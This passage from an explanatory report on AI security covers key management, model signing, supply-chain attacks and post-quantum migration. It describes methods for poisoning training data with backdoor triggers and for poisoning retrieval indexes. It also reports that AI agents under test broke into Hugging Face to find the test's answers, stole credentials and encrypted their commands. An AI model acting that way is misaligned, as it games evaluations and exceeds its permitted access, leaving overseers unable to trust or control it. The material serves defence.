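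Chuang and colleagues suggest that users list the individual processors they trust. This takes more work than accepting a whole product line, but it lets the owner remove a processor from the list on the day it leaves the rack. Keeping the list current will become more important as products reach the end of their lives. Intel plans to phase out SGX after its Diamond Rapids processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Removing a processor from the list only prevents future key releases to it, so the owner should treat any DEK it received while vulnerable as stolen.

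### The Microsoft key that should have retired

The best-known case of a key that still worked after its safeguards had failed did not involve TEEs. In May and June 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, published its findings on the breach in 2024.

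The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft's servers used it to sign login tokens, which show that a user has logged in, so anyone with the key could forge a token for any consumer account. Because of a separate flaw in Microsoft's checks, business email accepted these tokens too.

Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them entirely after one replacement contributed to a large outage that year. It had no automatic replacement process and no alert for keys that had stayed active too long. The State Department discovered the break-in, partly because it paid extra for detailed logs. The Board called the intrusion preventable. Microsoft could not establish how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

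Retiring the key on time would have made the stolen copy useless, as long as every service also stopped accepting it. Old enclaves pose the same problem, since replacing a machine achieves little if the KMS still accepts the old machine's attestation.

Microsoft has since moved its signing keys into HSMs that replace them automatically, and given more customers access to detailed logs at no extra charge. In April 2025 it said it had moved the signing service for consumer accounts into confidential virtual machines and was moving the one for business accounts. Those machines rely on AMD's and Intel's TEEs, but this is a good use for them because Microsoft owns the building, the servers and the keys. The TEEs mainly have to stop intruders who come in over the network, so the main threat is software-only attacks.

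### Better memory and independent tests

Most of the dispute about physical attacks would end if server processors checked the integrity and freshness of their memory. The processor could keep a counter for each block of memory, raise it by one at every write, and store a check value with the data:

*check = MAC(key, address, counter, data)*

Here MAC is a function that only someone with the key can compute. If an attacker drops the eighth write to a block, the memory still holds the check value for counter 7. The processor's counter is at 8, so the check fails. Including the counter in the encryption as well would stop the ciphertext from repeating.

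The counters are difficult to store. A terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and 8-byte counters for all of them would take up an eighth of the memory. The counters don't fit inside the processor, so they must be kept in memory and protected too. This is usually done with a tree, in which each counter protects a group of counters below it and only the top one stays in the processor. With groups of eight, 512 megabytes need 8 levels and a terabyte needs 12. A read could require a check at every level, although keeping recently used counters in the processor would avoid many of these checks. Manufacturers could probably start with the small areas that matter most, such as the attestation keys and the tables that record which virtual machine owns which memory.

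Accelerators need independent tests because TEE.fail got past Nvidia's attestation through the Intel half of the check, and so provides little evidence of how well the GPU protects its own secrets. An outside laboratory could take apart several current Blackwell machines and try to extract a GPU's attestation key, read weights from its memory or the links between chips, and pass off one machine's GPU as another's. Nvidia would have to agree beforehand that the laboratory could publish whatever it found. If the laboratory failed after six months, that would be reassuring about attacks by criminals and dishonest technicians, but much less so about attacks by a state that could keep trying for years.

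General-purpose processors may never be secure enough for the most valuable weights. The experts Gekker and colleagues surveyed ranked a purpose-built, tamper-resistant module for model weights eighth among their priorities and confidential computing fourth.

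## Whether keys protect against poisoned data and compromised suppliers

An unbreakable hardware security module (HSM) would still protect a poisoned training file, because it handles only the key, not the file's contents. Encryption keeps data secret, but keeping data genuine and unaltered is a separate goal, called integrity. Even unaltered data may have been bad when it was collected.

Authenticated encryption detects changes made by someone without the key. But anyone who can use the data encryption key (DEK) can encrypt a different file that passes the same check. Say a bank trains a fraud detector on a million labelled payments, and a contractor with permission to update the file relabels 300 fraudulent ones as honest. The storage software encrypts the new version under the bank's own key, so it decrypts without an error.

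An intruder on a server that only needs to read the weights can also forge them, because the symmetric key that decrypts the weights can also encrypt a replacement. Digital signatures avoid this problem because a server checks them with a public key and doesn't need the private key that creates them.

RAND's catalogue of controls recommends encrypting model weights for both confidentiality and integrity. However, the threats it lists for that measure to address are all forms of theft, which more accurately describes what the encryption protects against.

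### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard way to sign models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Hash. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens): *h₁ = Hash(file₁)*, *h₂ = Hash(file₂)* and so on.
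2. List. It writes the files and their hashes into a manifest, *M = (file₁, h₁), (file₂, h₂), …*
3. Sign. It computes *signature = Sign(private key, M)* and publishes the result in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. Verify. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with *M*, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

Users should verify before loading, because some model formats can run code as soon as a program opens them.

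If someone breaks into a download site and changes a single weight from 0.31 to 0.13, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest, so the check fails. If the intruder also changes the manifest to match, its signature fails instead, and nobody can make a new one without the private key.

Now suppose the publisher's own software collected poisoned web pages in March, and the publisher trained on them in April and signed the model in May. The weights contain a hidden fault, but they pass the signature check because they are the weights the publisher signed. A trusted execution environment (TEE) wouldn't catch the fault either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training outside the scope of their design, and an attested program runs poisoned weights the same way it runs good ones.

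Publishers can sign with a key they keep themselves or use Sigstore, an open-source signing system. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account, the system issues a certificate for that identity, and a public log records the signature. The publisher has no long-lived private key to lose, but anyone who takes over the account can sign as the publisher. *Sentry* (2025) applies signing to datasets as well as models.

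A valid signature offers little protection unless users also specify whose signature they expect. According to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026), a fake OpenAI repository that delivered password-stealing software reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, in May 2026. Its owner could have signed every file under another name, and software that accepted any valid signature would have reported success.

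### How many publishers sign

Adoption is uneven. Nvidia has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the standard. The reference software was less mature than these announcements suggest, since Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, was still labelled "alpha".

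Nvidia's instructions tell users to download the certificate for checking signatures from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. Someone who took over that service could therefore replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Users can avoid this by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it some other way, and keeping their own copy.

Hubs could get more publishers to sign their models by requiring signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face and three registries for ordinary software, found that mandates led more publishers to sign and that dedicated tools improved the quality of signatures. Users also have to check the signatures, and Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that awkward tools can lead people to skip verification.

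### Two hundred and fifty documents

Poisoned but validly signed models matter because attackers can poison a model without controlling a large share of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough for models of very different sizes. Earlier research had assumed that attackers needed to control a large share of the data. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

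The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The model was meant to produce gibberish when the prompt contained the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

The team trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated each set-up three times. They then gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

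With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made almost no difference. Its poisoned share was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 percent

An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 percent of that training set, as one earlier experiment assumed, would have had to plant about 155,000 such documents. If only 250 are planted, someone reading samples by hand is unlikely to find any of them. If the average training document has 1,000 tokens, the set contains 260 million documents, and a person who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

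Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The models otherwise behaved normally and rarely responded to phrases that resembled the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. If a company fine-tunes a model on customer emails, a few hundred poisoned ones could therefore be enough to create a backdoor, regardless of who holds the key to the file.

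The experiment has limits. Gibberish is only a nuisance, and documents full of random tokens are easy to filter out. The largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. A second backdoor, which switched the model's answers from English to German, faded slowly when the team continued training on clean text.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. They call the earlier evidence inconclusive. One study found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived, but its researchers tested only models with up to 7 billion weights. Another found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but its researchers had inserted them after pretraining. The work by Souly and colleagues is therefore good evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor with few documents, but much weaker evidence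 that the attacker could control a finished commercial model this way.

### Poisoned documents in a retrieval index

An attacker who can add documents to a company's retrieval index can make a model give false answers without affecting its training. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) chose a question and a false answer, then wrote short texts in two parts. The first part, which in the simplest version just repeated the question, made the search software select the text. The second part, written by a language model, led the answering model to the false answer. Adding five such texts per question to a collection of millions produced the chosen answer about 90 percent of the time.

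A supplier with access to a shared folder could use the same method to plant a false answer to "Which account do we pay this supplier into?" Encrypting the index with the customer's key wouldn't help, because the software decrypts every passage it retrieves, including false ones. Signatures would help more. Each department could sign the documents it approves, and the software could answer payment questions only from documents the finance department had signed. This works for policies and price lists, but it is hard to apply to incoming email, which comes from people the company has no reason to trust.

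### Where suppliers can introduce faults

A signature or key can help at each stage of the supply chain, though each one leaves something uncovered.

| Stage | Example of an attack | What helps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data and datasets | Someone changes a page after a dataset's curators have listed it | A signed list with a hash of every item | Pages that were already bad when the curators listed them |
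| Model hubs | An intruder alters a model's files | The publisher's signature, with a key the hub doesn't hold | A model that was faulty when the publisher signed it |
| Compressed copies | A third party adds a backdoor while compressing the weights | A signed record of every input and setting, so that others can repeat the job | A fault in the original weights |
| Libraries and build systems | Malicious code gets into an official release | Signing keys that the build itself cannot reach | Malicious code that the maintainers approved |
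| Outside vendors | An intruder uses a vendor's legitimate access | Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions | Data the vendor is supposed to have |

Datasets are often lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could buy expired domains from such a list and put new content there. The paper estimated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 of the 400 million images listed in LAION-400M, or 0.01 percent. If the curators record a hash of each image, users can detect replacements by checking it. Hashes don't stop the paper's other attack, in which the attacker edits a page, such as a Wikipedia article, just before the curators copy it. The hash then matches the poisoned version.

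*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, covers more of this problem than the OpenSSF standard does. Encryption is only one of its ten recommended practices. The agencies also advise organisations to track where data came from, check hashes, sign approved revisions, and seek assurances from companies that supply models. This advice is sound, but suppliers can't give reliable assurances about problems in their data that they don't know about.

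### Copies that nobody signed

Many people who run models on their own computers download a compressed copy of the weights rather than the version the publisher signed. The copy usually comes from a third party who has rounded each weight to about four bits. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest third party can validly sign a copy it has backdoored. The only way to link the copy to the original is to repeat the compression and compare the files.

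They examined the 198 eligible repositories among the 200 most popular on Hugging Face for GGUF, a common format for such copies. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the files reliably, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment.

The missing details matter because computers round numbers. For example, suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after the multiplication, 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0001. Compilers differ in choices like this, so two honest people can get slightly different compressed files.

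In a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main four-bit files from the published information. After they supplied two missing details, seven of eight compressed files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. Changing one compiler setting also removed the differences between the platforms they tested, with negligible loss of quality. The obstacle seems to be poor record-keeping more than technology, at least for recent files.

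Exact matching is worth the effort because approximate checks can miss tampering. Random tampering with up to about 0.2 percent of the weights, or 16 million in a model with 8 billion, could pass for normal variation between computers, and a carefully targeted change evaded the statistical test.

### Valid signatures on malicious code

AI companies build their products from thousands of code libraries that other people maintain. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of libraries for building websites. The attack, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral.

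The malicious TanStack packages carried valid signed statements of origin. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attackers got their code into files that TanStack's official release process reused. When the process ran, that code took a login token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish packages through Sigstore. The statements correctly named TanStack's repository and build process, so checking them against the expected source would not have revealed the attack.

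According to SLSA, a framework for grading the security of build systems, its third level would have blocked this route. That level requires the platform to isolate builds from each other and keep signing credentials where the build steps cannot reach them. TanStack's packages met only the second level, which requires neither. Independent rebuilders are another defence because they compile the same source on their own machines, so a problem with the original build machine doesn't affect them. Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so ordinary monitoring, with an alert for packages published by failed runs, could also have caught the attack within minutes.

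OpenAI was among the victims. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and copied a limited set of credentials from source-code repositories. Those repositories included the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no misuse of the certificates and no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or altered its software.

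The incident shows why signing keys shouldn't be stored in a code repository. If a key stays in an HSM, an intruder can request signatures only until their access is cut off. A copied key, like the one stolen from Microsoft, works until everyone stops accepting it. OpenAI replaced its certificates but didn't revoke the old ones immediately, because that might have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. It gave Mac users until 12 June to update and, in the meantime, worked with Apple and others to prevent new approvals of software signed with the old certificates.

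### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. They entered through a malicious dataset that made one of the site's processing machines run their code. From there they collected credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and service credentials. A later summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, reported that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and the only customer records accessed were technical data about searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, or with the software packages it distributes.

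These findings are reassuring, but they come from the company that suffered the breach. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove the intruder was unable to publish one. If a publisher had signed a model in June with a key that Hugging Face never held, users could check for themselves in August whether the files had changed, whatever access the intruder had.

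A signature on the malicious dataset would have helped much less. It would have shown which account uploaded the file, but the damage came from letting a stranger's dataset run code. Hugging Face closed that route, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, among the exposed material. Some customers' contact and account details were also exposed.

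Anthropic said nobody had accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and shut off the access the same day. The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for reporting security flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

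A bank with its own encryption key at Anthropic would not have been protected by it in this case. The key covers the bank's stored prompts and answers, but not the account manager's notes or the names of the bank's staff, which are kept in ordinary sales software. Those notes might reveal what the bank plans to build with the model. Customers who care about this should ask an AI company which vendors receive their account data and how quickly the company can cancel each vendor's access.

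The weights seem to have been spared because they were not in the systems the agents reached. Storing weights separately protects them even when an intruder can read everything in the sales department, but only if no credential in a business system also gives access to the systems that hold the weights.

### Hiding malicious files from scanners

Encryption can make poisoning and malware harder to find because scanners cannot inspect encrypted contents. If an owner uploads encrypted weights to a public hub, as the CryptoTensors format allows, the hub cannot check them. Attackers also use encryption to hide their activity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face encrypted many of their commands, and investigators had to decipher them before they could reconstruct the attack.

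The objection is strongest for public hubs, which handle files from strangers and don't have the keys. A company can decrypt and scan its own data at any time, so the objection matters little there. An AI provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer also has to decrypt the training file, and can check the contents then.

A publisher can reduce the problem on hubs by having an independent scanner examine the file before encryption. The scanner signs a statement that links its result to the hash of the unencrypted file. After decrypting the file, the user hashes it and checks that the hash matches the one in the statement. If the publisher doesn't want to show the weights to anyone, the scanner can run in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

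Scanners miss a lot even when they can read everything. The fake OpenAI repository contained a small program that downloaded the harmful code when a user ran it, so that code was not in the stored files. A backdoor in the weights is even harder to detect because it consists of ordinary numbers, with no malicious code. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped write the OpenSSF standard, treats signing and scanning as complements. It sells scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest, but the advice is right because a signature shows who published a file and a scan may show that the file is dangerous.

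### Verifiable records of training data

Signatures would do far more against poisoning if they covered the training data as well as the finished weights. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1 percent of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face even named their datasets in their metadata. Maruseac and colleagues want the OpenSSF format to include training sources eventually. But when Gekker and colleagues had experts rank AI security priorities, none of the top ten was specifically about tracing training data.

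A publisher could commit to its training data without releasing it. It would hash every document, hash those hashes in pairs, and continue until a single hash remained:

*h₁₂ = Hash(h₁, h₂)*, *h₁₂₃₄ = Hash(h₁₂, h₃₄)*, and so on

The publisher then signs the last hash together with the model's manifest. To prove later that a document was in a set of 260 million, the publisher needs to reveal only the document and one hash per level of the tree. The tree has 28 levels, because 2²⁸ is about 268 million, so at 32 bytes each the hashes take up 896 bytes. If the publisher sorts the documents by hash, it can also prove that a document was absent by showing the two neighbours it would have fallen between.

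Such a record would help most after someone discovers a poisoned document. Every publisher could check whether it had trained on that text, and customers could demand proof of the answer. The record wouldn't show that the data was clean. An attacker could also give each copy of a poisoned document a different hash by changing one comma in each, so investigators would still need to search the text itself.

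The publisher could also sign a record of one dataset and train on another. Repeating the training to check would take as much computing as the original run, and Liu and Tsai's results suggest that it might not produce identical weights. Training inside a TEE is more promising, because the hardware could sign a statement linking the hash of the data to the hash of the resulting weights. The extra computing this requires on Nvidia's Blackwell chips is modest and looks acceptable for a model that will be used in a hospital or a bank.

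An experiment could test how much these records help in finding backdoors. One team would plant several kinds of backdoor in the training data of a fairly large model, using fluent text instead of gibberish, and then put the model through normal safety training. Two other teams would look for the backdoors, one with only the finished model and the other with the full training record as well. If few backdoors survived the safety training, the 250-document result would be much less worrying for commercial models. If the backdoors survived and only the team with the records found them, regulators and large customers would have a strong reason to require such records before relying on a signed model.

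## Whether today's encryption will last as long as the data

Signatures and wrapped keys depend on mathematical problems that have no known quick solution. If someone finds one, they can read every file that relied on that problem, including copies stolen years earlier. An attacker can therefore steal encrypted data now, store it cheaply and wait. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

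AI companies hold a lot that is worth collecting. A leading model's weights fit on one drive, and a law firm's chats take up far less. The weights may be unremarkable in three years, when rivals have caught up, but a hospital's chats about a named patient can harm that patient for decades. Harvesting is therefore probably a bigger threat to AI companies' customers than to most model owners. The exception is an owner whose model could help someone build a weapon, because that danger doesn't fade when better models appear.

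### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this risk. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years its owner needs to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break it. The data is in danger if

*x + y > z*

Suppose a hospital must keep its chats secret for 10 years, needs 2 years to migrate, and uses encryption that will last another 8. Since 10 + 2 = 12, the hospital is four years short:

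- A chat from three years ago needs only seven more years of secrecy, so it is safe.
- A chat from today must stay secret until year 10, so it is exposed for two years.
- A chat from the last day of the migration must stay secret until year 12, so it is exposed for four.

Four years' worth of chats are at risk, from those written two years ago to those written just before the migration ends. The hospital has already written half of them, so even an instant migration would leave two years' worth exposed. For weights that lose their value after three years, the sum is 3 + 2 = 5, well below 8.

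Nobody knows *z*, so it is easier for the hospital to ask how confident it is that its encryption will last 12 years. Until recently, the answer depended mostly on when someone would build a large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations in far fewer steps. AI models can now also find mathematical weaknesses in encryption, which may shorten *z* without new hardware or warning.

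### Which layer would break

The data encryption key (DEK) is usually a 256-bit AES key, which has a large security margin against the best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm. The algorithm needs roughly the square root of the number of possible keys in steps, or about 2¹²⁸ instead of 2²⁵⁶. A quantum computer that did a billion steps a second would still take about 10²² years. A million such machines would finish only a thousand times sooner, because the search is hard to divide among machines.

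No published work shows AI coming close to breaking AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a simplified version of the cipher, but the attack affects no system in use. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, Claude sped up an existing line of attack on seven rounds of AES-128. Full AES uses 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key.

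RSA, a widely used public-key method, is much more vulnerable. Its security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors. The following example uses tiny numbers to wrap a DEK, here the number 4. The customer's public key is 33 with the exponent 3, and the private key is 7.

1. Wrap. The software computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 31 after division by 33. It stores 31 beside the encrypted data.
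2. Unwrap. The key management service (KMS) computes 31⁷ and takes the remainder after division by 33, which is 4.
3. Attack. A thief who has copied the 31 factors the public number 33 into 3 × 11 and computes (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The private key is the number that leaves 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. Since 3 × 7 = 21, that number is 7, and the thief can unwrap the DEK.

Real keys use primes with hundreds of digits, and the software adds random padding to the DEK. Ordinary computers can't factor the product of two such primes in any useful time, but a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could. Lengthening the key helps much less against a quantum attack than against an ordinary one. By NIST's ratings, going from a 2,048-bit key to a 3,072-bit key makes an ordinary attack about 65,000 times harder. It makes a quantum attack only about 3.4 times harder, because the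 work in Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the key length.

Whether this affects a customer who brings its own key encryption key (KEK) depends partly on which cloud holds the key. On Microsoft's Azure, OpenAI tells customers to choose an RSA key, and Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Azure Key Vault* requires an RSA key of at least 3,072 bits that can only wrap and unwrap. On AWS, both companies use symmetric keys, as Anthropic's set-up instructions specify. OpenAI also uses a 256-bit AES key on Oracle's cloud. The difference is probably because Microsoft has long offered symmetric keys only in a more expensive product.

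OpenAI stores the wrapped DEK as metadata on the file it protects, so a thief who copies the file may well get the wrapped key too. A thief who could break RSA could then decrypt the file without attacking AES. This would also require the customer's public key, but RSA doesn't rely on public keys staying secret.

RSA wrapping also weakens crypto-shredding. Nobody can recreate a symmetric KEK after a hospital destroys it, but anyone who still has an RSA public key and can factor its modulus can recalculate the destroyed private key. Chats the hospital erased this way therefore stay unreadable only while RSA remains unbroken.

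Some public-key steps remain even when the KEK is symmetric. When OpenAI sends a new DEK to a customer's KMS for wrapping, the DEK travels over a TLS connection, whose keys are normally agreed using public-key methods. An eavesdropper who recorded the connection and later broke that key agreement would have the DEK. Releasing a key to a trusted execution environment (TEE) has the same weakness, because the KMS encrypts the DEK to the TEE's public key and the message passes through the provider's machines.

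Many of these steps use elliptic curves, a public-key method with shorter keys than RSA that Shor's algorithm would also break.

| Layer | Usual method | What an attacker gains by breaking RSA or elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data under a DEK | AES-256 | Nothing directly |
| DEK wrapped by a symmetric KEK | AES-256 | Nothing directly |
| DEK wrapped by an RSA KEK | RSA | The DEK, including from old copies |
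| Prompts and DEKs sent over a network or to a TEE | Elliptic curves or RSA, then AES | The contents of recorded traffic, unless it used newer methods |
| Attestations, firmware and signed models | Elliptic curves or RSA | The ability to forge signatures from then on |

### What the AI companies found

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the push (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). They include Amazon,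 Google, Microsoft and Oracle, whose clouds hold the keys of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government. They did not publish the names of the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the main new standards.

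Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) independently assessed the discovery, though it had learned of it from its American partner. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. He saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

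NIST (2026) remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the research NIST assessed seems to be the published lattice papers, not the private disclosures. The assurance about the undisclosed weaknesses comes from the companies' joint statement.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's choice of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA might do as a stopgap. This is a guess, though an expert one, since Valsorda maintains a widely used cryptography library. Soghoian reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of those curves, was broken, with the caution that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people.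 Andy Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the Financial Times for the claim that RSA is unaffected.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He later retreated to "follow the NSA guidelines", according to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026).

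If Valsorda is right, the discovery matters more for attestation than for RSA-wrapped DEKs. Intel's standard attestations for SGX and TDX use signatures on P-256, while AMD's SEV-SNP uses the larger curve P-384. Someone who could forge P-256 signatures could fake an Intel attestation without opening a server or stealing a key. But the attack would have to be practical, and the official statements don't indicate what resources it would take.

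AES is probably not affected. The post-quantum standards the agencies recommend replace public-key methods, so switching to them would do little about a weakness in AES.

The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, which is a good reason to hide the method. But the secrecy means a bank can't tell from the official statements whether to fix its RSA-wrapped keys or its network connections first. Soghoian worries that people without solid information will rush their migrations, which costs more and can take important systems down. Valsorda's post appeared on the day of the NSA's announcement, so hiding the algorithm's name may not slow a capable attacker much. Naming it would probably help defenders more, unless the name alone would give away the method.

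Further details may be slow to appear. Soghoian cites a 6 December Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. The agency has also proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings.

### What migration requires

Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They had planned to take several more years. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that its dates "aren't optional". For the hospital in the earlier example, cutting the migration from two years to about seven months would reduce the time its encryption has to last from 12 years to 10.6. The other ten years are how long patients need their data kept secret, which the hospital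 can't shorten.

The work starts with an inventory, the first of six steps in the NSA's advisory, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). For each key, the owner needs to know the algorithm, what the key protects, how long that data must stay secret, and who can replace the key. A customer that looks only at its own KMS will miss its provider's network connections and the chips that sign attestations.

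The next job is to replace RSA wrapping. Where the KMS offers a symmetric KEK, that is the simplest fix. Otherwise the owner can use ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum method for establishing keys. Unlike RSA, ML-KEM doesn't encrypt a DEK that the owner already has. It produces a fresh secret *k*, which then wraps the DEK with AES:

*(k, c) = Encapsulate(public key)*

*wrapped DEK = Wrap(k, DEK)*

The software stores *c* and the wrapped DEK with the data and erases *k*. To open the file, the KMS computes *k = Decapsulate(private key, c)* and uses *k* to unwrap the DEK. In the largest version of ML-KEM, which the NSA requires for national security systems, *c* is 1,568 bytes, while a DEK wrapped with 3,072-bit RSA is 384 bytes. The difference is negligible compared with the size of a contract or a weight file.

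The owner then has to rewrap the old DEKs, which doesn't require re-encrypting the data. Rewrapping a million DEKs, with two KMS requests for each and a thousand requests a second, would take about 33 minutes. But customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can't start this themselves, because neither company lets a customer switch to a different KEK and keep access to its old data. A customer with an RSA key on Azure can open a new workspace under a symmetric key elsewhere, but its history stays under RSA until the provider offers rewrapping. In the joint statement, the companies promise to migrate their "own systems" but don't mention keys in customers' cloud accounts. The provider also has to delete the old wrapped DEKs from its backups, because an attacker who breaks RSA could recover a DEK from any remaining copy.

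Signatures need replacing too, including those on attestations and models. Publishers can re-sign existing models with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method, and should do so before anyone can forge the old signatures. Chips are harder to update, and the NSA warns that owners may find it difficult or impossible to change a device's firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys on which a chip's attestations depend) after buying it. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, so a small security processor may lack the memory for it. A company that orders AI servers in 2027 without checking whether their chips can use ML-DSA may have to replace them early. Even after new chips arrive, a KMS that still accepts the old kind of attestation will accept forged ones.

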